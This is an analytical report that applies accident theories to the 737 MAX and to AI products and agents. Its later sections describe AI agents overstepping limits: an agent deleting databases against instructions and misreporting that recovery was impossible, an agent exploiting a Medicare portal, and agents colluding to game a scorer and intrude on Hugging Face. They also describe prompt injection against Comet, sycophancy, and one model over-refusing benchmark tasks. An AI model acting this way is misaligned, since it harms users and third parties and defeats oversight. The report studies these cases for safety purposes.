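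| Eight new or revised procedures, with training | Helps pilots connect the symptoms | Saves some time |
| Boeing separates wires in the trim system | One fault has fewer ways to spread to its neighbours | None |

If the readings from the two vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the computers switch off the whole speed trim system, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight and tell the crew. This comparison bears on both interactive complexity and coupling, because it removes an unexpected interaction and also isolates a failed part from the rest, which meets part of Perrow's definition of loose coupling.

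The limit on authority belongs almost entirely under coupling. In the original design, several commands could add up to more than the pilots could hold. The new software stops moving the stabilizer at a position that leaves enough elevator movement to control the aircraft's pitch. The FAA said it wanted safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure to be "not dependent on the timeliness of the flightcrew". In terms of the recovery condition, the agency wanted a window long enough that the crew's speed would not matter.

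The agency applied this aim to more than MCAS. While reviewing the safety analysis, the FAA and Boeing found an extremely remote computer failure, unrelated to the vanes, that would also have required the pilots to respond quickly. Boeing added the check between the two computers to address it.

The redesign did less to address the cluster of alerts. The revised procedures still include checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing airspeeds and disagreeing altitudes, so a crew with a faulty vane may still face several warnings at once. But the stabilizer should no longer be pushing the nose down while they work out the cause. The FAA required the missing angle-of-attack alert because the new procedures direct pilots to respond to it, though the agency did not consider its absence unsafe in itself.

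The FAA put a lot of effort into loosening the coupling, but that is weak evidence that tight coupling was the main cause. A regulator has reason to prefer a software fix even when pilots' ignorance did as much harm, because software behaves the same way on every flight and pilots forget their training.

David, Momoh and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Swiss Cheese and STAMP Model*, tried to measure the improvement. They simulated ten seconds of stabilizer movement under each design and calculated the root mean square deviation from the starting position, a kind of average that gives large deviations extra weight. It fell from 1.68 degrees with the original MCAS to 0.79 with the new one. The simulation had no pilot and no sensors, so it measures only how far each version moves the stabilizer, and the improvement follows from the assumption that the new MCAS stops after 0.9 degrees. The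 simulated original also moves the stabilizer 2.8 degrees, past the 2.5-degree limit they list for it, and applying that limit lowers the 1.68 figure to about 1.63.

Their figures from airline service are more informative. They count two crashes in 400,000 flight hours before the redesign and none in more than three million since. At the earlier rate, one would expect about fifteen crashes in three million hours. If these figures are even roughly right, the redesign worked. But Boeing introduced all the changes together, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which helped most.

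### Applying Perrow to the whole aircraft

Some writers apply Perrow's theory to the 737 MAX as a whole and also conclude that it was both interactively complex and tightly coupled. They argue that the new engines changed how the aircraft handled, which led Boeing to add MCAS, and that this linked propulsion tightly to flight control in a way that was hard to foresee. They see MCAS as an example of Perrow's warning that a precaution can create a new way to fail, and say the pilots could not intervene because the system was too complex and left them too little time.

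The flight records support only part of this account. The engines were the reason for MCAS, but no engine failure played a part on any of the three flights, so the engines don't explain how the trouble spread from the vane. The pilots did intervene, the captain of Lion Air 610 more than twenty times. Boeing added MCAS to meet a rule about how the aircraft feels to a pilot, not simply to prevent stalls. The FAA explains that without it, the control column in some small parts of the flight envelope would have felt lighter than the regulations allow. The rule exists for safety, so the warning about precautions still applies, but less directly.

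Perrow did not count every disaster in a complex and tightly coupled system as a system accident. He set apart those that happened because managers ignored dangers they knew about, which can be explained without a theory of unexpected interactions. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about how its seals would behave in the cold.

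The MAX crashes may belong in this category. *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure*, a May 2019 post on the blog Understanding Society, makes an early version of the argument, drawing on Perrow and two other scholars of organisational failure. It concludes that Boeing put cost and speed ahead of its engineers' judgement, and that the FAA deferred to the company. The author relied on press coverage and called the analysis preliminary, but later evidence is consistent with this conclusion. Sterman and Quinn report that Boeing's internal messages showed its engineers and test pilots knew about the MCAS problem well before the crashes.

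The argument has a gap for the first crash. Some engineers knew how MCAS could behave, but the program's leaders told the House committee's staff that they had not known important facts about it. If that is true, some people in the company knew of the danger, but those with the power to stop the aircraft did not. That would be a serious management failure, but a different one from ignoring a warning.

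The second crash fits Perrow's category better. By mid-November 2018, Boeing's leaders and the FAA knew what a false reading could do. Sterman and Quinn write that Boeing, including its chief executive, repeatedly declared the aircraft safe while the redesign ran late. "Ignored" is still too strong, because Boeing had issued its bulletin and the FAA its directive. Both accepted a known danger for some months and relied on pilots to contain it.

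The crashes were not normal accidents in the sense of being inevitable, because Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46 tanker. "Neither" is the right answer in that sense, and the crashes give little support to Perrow's claim that some systems will have catastrophes however well people run them. But bad management does not explain what happened in the cockpit. Pilots would probably have coped if the same managers had concealed the tanker's version instead, so the decision to conceal MCAS was deadly because of how the 737 MAX version behaved.

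### Downer's rational accidents

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, John Downer describes "rational accidents", which result from beliefs that engineers held for good reasons but that turned out to be wrong. These accidents are neither inevitable in Perrow's sense nor the fault of careless managers.

Downer starts with the difficulty of extreme reliability. To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand everything likely to happen to it in that time. To reach 100,000 hours, they also have to allow for events ten times rarer. Each further step makes it more likely that their tests and models miss something important. The critical systems of modern airliners fail less than once in a billion hours, far beyond what tests can establish. Downer thinks the industry got there by studying its failures closely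 and changing its designs slowly. It is still rational to expect some accidents.

He does not put the MAX crashes in this category. He writes that they were "rooted in avoidable design shortcomings", and the record mostly supports him. A rational accident arises from circumstances too rare for anyone to have thought of testing. David and colleagues' figures imply one crash in about 200,000 hours, 5,000 times more often than once in a billion hours. Even if the fleet had flown several times as many hours as they estimate, the danger was not especially rare. Lemme's count of false high readings shows that the triggering fault was familiar, and a simulator session could have revealed its combined effect.

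One of Boeing's mistakes does resemble Downer's description. The company's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds followed official guidance, so an engineer could hold it in good faith, at least until the 2012 simulator test.

Downer's account also helps explain how MCAS escaped scrutiny. Regulators can demand more tests for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but he argues that they can never perfectly define a light modification. Boeing described MCAS as an addition to speed trim, which made it look like a light modification of a proven function.

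### Inadequate control and wrong beliefs

The engineer Nancy Leveson, who with Dulac and Marais criticised Perrow's focus on broken parts, explains accidents differently. In her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process (STAMP), an accident happens when nobody enforces a safety constraint, a limit on how a system may behave. For MCAS, one such constraint would be never moving the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the column.

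In this theory, a system has several levels of control, and each controller acts on a process model, its representation of the process under its control. Feedback keeps this model accurate. If the feedback fails, a controller can give a harmful order even though every part works.

David and colleagues apply the theory to the MAX, with the FAA at the top, Boeing below it and the pilots at the bottom, and find gaps at each level. The FAA did not know how MCAS behaved, Boeing was wrong about how pilots would respond, and the pilots did not understand a function that nobody had described to them. One can extend their analysis to the flight-control computer, which was acting on a false angle-of-attack value.

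Leveson's theory fits the record well, and it explains more easily than Perrow's how MCAS could have worked as specified. It also covers concealment naturally, because concealment leaves someone's process model without a necessary part.

It also fits the months between the crashes. The directive corrected some of what pilots believed about the aircraft, but it did not correct Boeing's and the FAA's belief that a crew with written instructions would respond correctly and in time.

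But the theory is too broad to show whether one design is more dangerous than another, because almost any accident involves inadequate control of something. Its breadth can also hide differences between cases. David and colleagues write that the two crashes followed nearly identical paths and that both crews struggled against about 21 activations. That number is roughly right for Lion Air 610, but MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines 302, and the crew blocked the third activation with the cutout switches.

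A correct mental model was not enough on that flight either, because the crew identified the trim problem and still could not recover. David and colleagues' control structure shows who directs and informs whom, but not how long anyone has to act on what they learn. The recovery condition adds that time limit, and it is compatible with Leveson's view because a wrong mental model is one thing that slows understanding.

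Leveson's approach recommends building constraints into the machine rather than simply calling for disclosure. Correcting the pilots' beliefs helps only if they then act in time, whereas a built-in constraint does not depend on their beliefs. The new limit on the stabilizer's position, for example, protects even a crew that has never heard of MCAS.

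## Hidden automated authority in AI products

A chatbot usually has less automated authority than MCAS had, because it directly changes only the text on a user's screen, and the user decides whether to act on it. But software can shape the answer without asking the user, by choosing which model responds, adding instructions to the request or fetching stored data about the user. The company can also replace the model between conversations. People make that decision, but it changes the limits of an automatic function that users already rely on.

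### Sending a request to another model

Products that offer several models often use a program called a router, which sorts each request by topic, difficulty or risk and passes it to one of the models. The replies all appear in the same window, so the user may not notice when the model changes.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that a router would choose among models in ChatGPT, and it listed those models in the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model (Fortune, 2025). In September OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, for safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT might switch to a more careful model for a single message, and that it would name the active model if the user asked (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first described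 this as a safeguard for people in acute distress. Users could learn that the safety routing existed, but according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they could not turn it off or easily tell when it happened.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, describes a 2026 case. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Automatic classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. At first, only a test version of its command-line program notified users of a switch, although OpenAI's API request logs also showed which model had responded. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other programs within days.

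Until then, the switch was hidden from programmers using those other programs, so a programmer who got poor code could blame an unclear request or a hard problem. The checks also applied to whole accounts, so a flagged user could apparently lose the stronger model for unrelated work. But the coupling was loose because a programmer can test code before using it and can try again with another model. Users could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead of accounts in most cases.

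Rerouting also gives users some slack, because they still get an answer. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted what appears to be OpenAI's warning that traffic above certain thresholds would produce an error instead. An error is easy to see, but it stops any program that depends on the model. A fallback with a notice avoids both the interruption and the confusion.

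Anthropic went further in concealing a restriction on Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic visibly redirected flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model. For requests about developing frontier AI, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it weakened the same model's answers without telling the user. Willison (2026) and the blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted the relevant passage of the system card. Anthropic's methods included changing the prompt, lightly retraining the model and adjusting its internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

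Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of a 319-page document but hid whether it was active in a particular conversation. Even a user who had read the paragraph could not tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt. Anthropic's argument that few users would notice any effect resembles Boeing's argument that MCAS worked only far outside normal flight. A function that rarely activates affects fewer people, but those people have little experience to help them recognise it.

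Critics told Anthropic that a tool should either do what its user asks or make clear that it won't. Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the restriction visible and to have flagged requests fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher who had built an experiment on a weakened answer might have lost weeks of work, but could usually repeat the experiment.

Visible fallbacks can also have unexpected effects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the evaluators who ran Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The testing company Artificial Analysis published scores that blended the two models' answers. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of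 scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It could do this because the switches were visible, whereas covertly weakened answers would have lowered the scores without any explanation.

Anthropic now explains on its help pages how users can return to the stronger model. It warns that the fallback may recur if the flagged request is still in the conversation, and suggests editing the request to avoid this.

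### Changing a deployed model

A company can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then a main ChatGPT model, in the year after its launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the April 2025 update went wrong. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

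OpenAI trains its models partly with several reward signals, which score responses to make some kinds more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the new signal probably made the flattery worse.

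This is close to what Perrow means by an unexpected interaction, although no part had broken. OpenAI tested the combined model, unlike Boeing, which never tested pilots with MCAS and the other alerts together. But OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

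*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that disasters blamed on unforeseeable interactions often involve dangers that people already knew about and did not act on. This is partly true of the OpenAI update, since the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. But that does not mean it knew these particular changes would make the model sycophantic. The test applied to Lion Air 610 was whether the people responsible had actually worked out the interaction. By that test, the update was closer to a system accident than to a component failure.

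Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating a large model as a single component, because this hides the many parts and human choices that went into it. OpenAI could not tell from the finished model's good results how the new signals had affected one another. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations too readily accept good test results as evidence of safety. The April launch fits this argument, since OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than its testers' unease.

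Users did not know about the change because OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. OpenAI did not know how the new model would behave at scale. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users were exposed for up to five days. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

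For OpenAI the coupling was loose, because it still had the old model and could soften the new one's behaviour while it prepared to switch back. But a user's chance to recover ended when they acted on a bad answer. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated feeling hungry and dizzy, which it supplied. The exchange shows what the model would write but doesn't show that it harmed a patient. A person with the disorder could have skipped a meal because of such an answer long before the rollback.

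### Hidden instructions

Most chatbots receive a system prompt, text that the company adds before the user's message in every conversation. Changing it requires no retraining and can affect answers at once, so OpenAI could use it as a quick remedy for GPT-4o.

It can spread a fault just as quickly. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up South Africa in its replies on the social network X. VentureBeat quoted xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, Grok repeated claims of "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes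 the claims as false.

The change to Grok's prompt was hidden from users and, if xAI's account is right, from the colleagues who should have approved it. xAI restored the earlier prompt and issued its statement by 16 May, according to The Decoder. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders cannot easily verify xAI's explanation. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, which it attributed to a former OpenAI employee.

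The author of an instruction may not know how a model will apply it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". In July 2025 Grok produced toxic replies again, and xAI removed a directive from its prompt. If xAI had published its prompts as promised, anyone could have read that directive beforehand, but they still would not have known what Grok would write.

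Restoring the old prompt was easy, but Grok's replies were already public. Nobody had to approve a reply before other people on X could read and copy it. The same prompt in a private chatbot would have given each user time to dismiss the answer before anyone else saw it.

### Background access to data and memory

An assistant may store facts from earlier conversations or connect to a user's email and other accounts, and the software can then add this information to a request without the user typing it. Users may have agreed to this months earlier, and they often can't see which information affected an answer. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

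Perplexity's browser, Comet, is a more serious case. Its agent carries out tasks on websites without stopping for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reports that security researchers found several ways to manipulate Comet in 2025. A malicious web page could contain text that the agent would treat as commands, an attack known as prompt injection. Specially crafted web addresses could make the agent extract data from services the user had connected.

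In such an attack, the user knows that Comet has access to the connected service, but not that a stranger's text is directing it. The agent combines the user's permission with content from an untrusted website, and data can leak without either malfunctioning. The attacker may have a copy of the data by the time the task ends. Perplexity can then fix the vulnerability and the user can disconnect the account, but neither can retrieve the data. The researchers found vulnerabilities, so the danger is clearer than the number of people harmed. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

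### Where the cases fall on Perrow's grid

| Case | What was hidden, and from whom | Interactive complexity | When harm became hard to reverse | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting | That a weaker model was answering, from many programmers | Moderate, since OpenAI had planned the switch | When someone relied on the poorer code | Loose |
| Fable 5's covert limits | Which answers Anthropic had weakened, from AI developers | High for users | When someone relied on a weakened answer | Loose |
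| GPT-4o update | The change from users, and its effect from OpenAI too | High | When a user acted on an answer | Loose for OpenAI, variable for users |
| Grok's altered prompt | The instruction, from users and reportedly from reviewers | High | When other people read a public reply | Fairly tight |
| Comet's data access | That outsiders could direct the agent, from its users | High | When the data reached an attacker | Tight |

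The cases give some support to the idea that most hidden automation in AI products is complex but loosely coupled. Three of the five were loosely coupled, at least for the company, and all were complex to some degree for the people they affected. But these well-known cases were chosen to illustrate different mechanisms, so they do not show how common each combination is. They also come mostly from the companies' own accounts or press reports, which would not include hidden changes that nobody noticed.

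In the loosely coupled cases, a person could check the model's output, ignore it or ask someone else before it had any effect, which gave the system slack. Grok and Comet had no such person, because Grok published its own replies and Comet acted on the accounts directly. Coupling in these products therefore depends more on what happens to the output than on which mechanism the company hid, and a hidden system prompt can be part of either kind of product.

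Concealment makes the person a weaker safeguard, because someone who thinks they are using the same model as yesterday will probably trust it just as much. The GPT-4o update may have weakened this safeguard further, since a model that encourages impulsive action shortens the time between reading an answer and acting on it. A user who followed such advice at once would be a counterexample to the proposition. The reply to the user who feigned an eating disorder shows that the model gave such advice, but not that anyone followed it.

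A clearer counterexample is a system that uses an answer automatically. When Fable 5 switched to a weaker model during a long test task, that model's work could feed into the next step without anyone reading it. In a conversation, the user would have had time to notice the switch and start again.

A fault in a loosely coupled system can also be large. OpenAI could easily undo its update, but did so only after the model had been answering a very large number of people for days. Restoring the old model could not help anyone who had already acted on a harmful answer.

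### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues provide the best available counts of what developers tell people about their agents. From 95 candidates, they selected 30 widely used products that could act with some independence: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. They recorded 45 kinds of information about each, as of 31 December 2025. Several of their counts correspond roughly to the four things a responsible person needs to know about automated authority.

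| What a person needs to know | Findings for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| That an AI agent is involved | 21 had no documented practice of disclosing this by default |
| What it is doing now | 10 gave detailed records of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only notices about usage limits |
| How much it can do | 25 had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about outside testing |
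| How to stop it | 20 had a documented way to pause or stop, while 4 ran autonomously without one |

The figures on stopping agents are more encouraging than the others, but they don't show some differences between products. Some business platforms don't let a customer stop a single agent, only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Two of the five browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, gave users no way to step in during a task. A person who notices a mistake mid-task can then do little about it, however well they understand the agent.

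Safety testing was the most poorly documented area. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, more than half, compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries, about one in six. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. For the other nine, a user might know what the underlying model can do without knowing how it behaves when it has tools and permission to act.

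These counts are based on public documents. The researchers did not test the products, so an agent with no documented stop button may still have one, and a documented button may not work well. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Safety results are also an imperfect guide to whether users know an agent's limits, because few users read them.

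Even a developer that discloses everything it knows may not know enough about its own product. Almost all of the 30 agents depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one change to a model could affect many products whose makers had no part in it. In Perrow's terms this is a common-mode connection. HubSpot, which sells business software, automatically selects among OpenAI's models for the agents its customers build. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with those agents, and that the customers cannot inspect the model.

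## AI agent incidents classified on both dimensions

An AI agent gets its authority from the tools its developer provides, the accounts and passwords its user connects, and sometimes access it finds by itself. Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, but the person who sets up an agent nearly always knows it exists. That person is more likely to be wrong about how much the agent can do and how to stop it.

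We can compare incidents of this kind by asking what authority the agent had, who knew about that authority, which interaction surprised people, how long people had to recover, and what would have stopped the harm. Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 have first-hand accounts detailed enough to answer these questions. All six became news, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents fail in each way.

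### Instructions that nothing enforced

Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. It did so during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he then found that the rollback worked. He suspected that the agent had invented its answer or did not know which recovery options existed, according to Fortune (2025).

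Lemkin knew that the agent could change his application, since that was its job. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, which the platform did not enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted live "production" data and that this should never be possible. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically and announced a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot touch live code. Either measure would have prevented the deletion. Tom's Hardware reported that Masad also promised that a code freeze would hold in future.

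This was close to what Perrow calls a component failure accident. The agent disregarded an instruction and used its access to delete the data. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad said the company had backups, so the coupling was looser than it looked to Lemkin. The agent's false answer hid a way to recover the data, and a more trusting user might have given up.

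An unenforced instruction also failed in February 2026. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This worked for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). When she connected her main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

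Yue's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is that her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and her instruction got lost. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the agent's software automatically compacts the conversation by replacing the earlier part with a shorter summary, and the model continues from the summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it. In Yue's case, the summary would have recorded the email clean-up without the condition she had attached to it.

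Compaction is therefore hidden automation inside the agent. It runs without the user's approval and can remove a limit the user relies on. Yue knew enough about compaction to identify it afterwards, but she had no warning that it had removed her condition. Her test inbox was too small to reveal the problem, and Boeing's simulator tests had a similar gap because they left out the other alerts.

Yue could not stop the agent from her phone either. A screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and by 6:03 she had told it to stop three times while it kept running commands. She ran to the computer hosting it. Typing "stop" was the natural response, as pulling on the control column was in the 737 MAX, but neither stopped the automation. At least one of the commands moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so some of the damage may have been reversible.

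The cause is less certain than the agent's failure to stop. CoClaw, a site about OpenClaw, notes that nobody has independently confirmed that compaction removed the instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails. In any of these accounts, Yue would have kept her emails if the email tool itself had required her approval for each deletion, whatever text was in the model's context.

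### A token that could delete everything

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent found that two credentials did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the production database and its backups.

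Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know it could also delete storage, and he writes that he would never have kept it in a file if he had. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the widest access the company offered. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane complains that customers could not restrict a token to particular operations. Both can be right, because a token limited to the staging environment should have blocked this deletion, even if it could still have deleted anything in staging.

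The incident combined four ordinary things: a testing task, a stray token, a storage volume that the agent mistook for a test copy, and backups stored in the same place as the data. The shared volume is a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense, since one command deleted both the database and its backups. The combination also surprised Railway, whose chief executive replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

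The coupling was tight because the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface for programs, which carried out deletions at once. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface for programs, and Abdelwahab describes the general aim as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

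For more than 30 hours, Crane believed that his newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from the rental firms he served, and the firms had no record of who they were. Railway then recovered the data. It kept separate disaster copies at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The data could therefore still be recovered days after the deletion, but that was too late for the rental firms' Saturday morning pickups.

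Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of details that come from the chatbot. The model wrote the explanation afterward, in response to a question, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command. Railway confirmed the token's permissions and the instant deletion, so those facts do not depend on the agent's explanation.

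### Access that nobody had granted

OpenAI's agents caused the other three incidents, all in mid-2026, by using access that nobody had meant to give them. The earliest involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from a national health institute and turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. It found a weakness in the portal, read public and non-public files, and created a small test file on the server.

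OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Its researchers knew the agent could look things up online, but did not intend it to get around a refusal. Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, did not know an agent was there.

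| Event (Australian time) | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented it | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

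OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September.

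Faster notice could not have undone the reading of the files, which took about an hour, but it would have closed the portal's weakness to other intruders sooner. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. By that measure, the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email look long, although there is no evidence that anyone else used the weakness. The government later accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

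A week after the Medicare breach, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's technical report on the later Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full capability. All the agents could fetch software packages from one internal service, using the same credentials. Since May, some had been leaving notes for one another on that service.

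On 26 June, agents obtained administrator control of this service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made the service unavailable. Responders discovered how much control the agents had only after this outage. They took the service offline, withdrew the credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. Stopping the run at any time in the eight days between the takeover and the outage would have been enough, but staff did not understand what they were seeing.

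### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models then communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that one agent started a message board on the shared package service on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack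 on Hugging Face.

The agents' tasks helped cause this. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. It had also trained the main model involved, which it never intended to release, to persist with difficult work. Agents that could not solve their tasks searched their environment for another way to get a passing score and found other agents.

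OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Much of their effort therefore went into defeating a safeguard that did not exist. Their mistake was similar to that of pilots who trusted an AOA DISAGREE alert that did not work.

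The agents don't seem to have been trying to damage Hugging Face. An employee who worked on its investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But METR found that agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their tasks.

The attack on Hugging Face's systems ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents went from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. An alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's own systems led the company to discover on 20 July that the attack was connected to its evaluation, which it then stopped.

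Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's admission that it missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack began, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On-call staff saw the same kind of activity on 27 June. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the activity's significance in early July.

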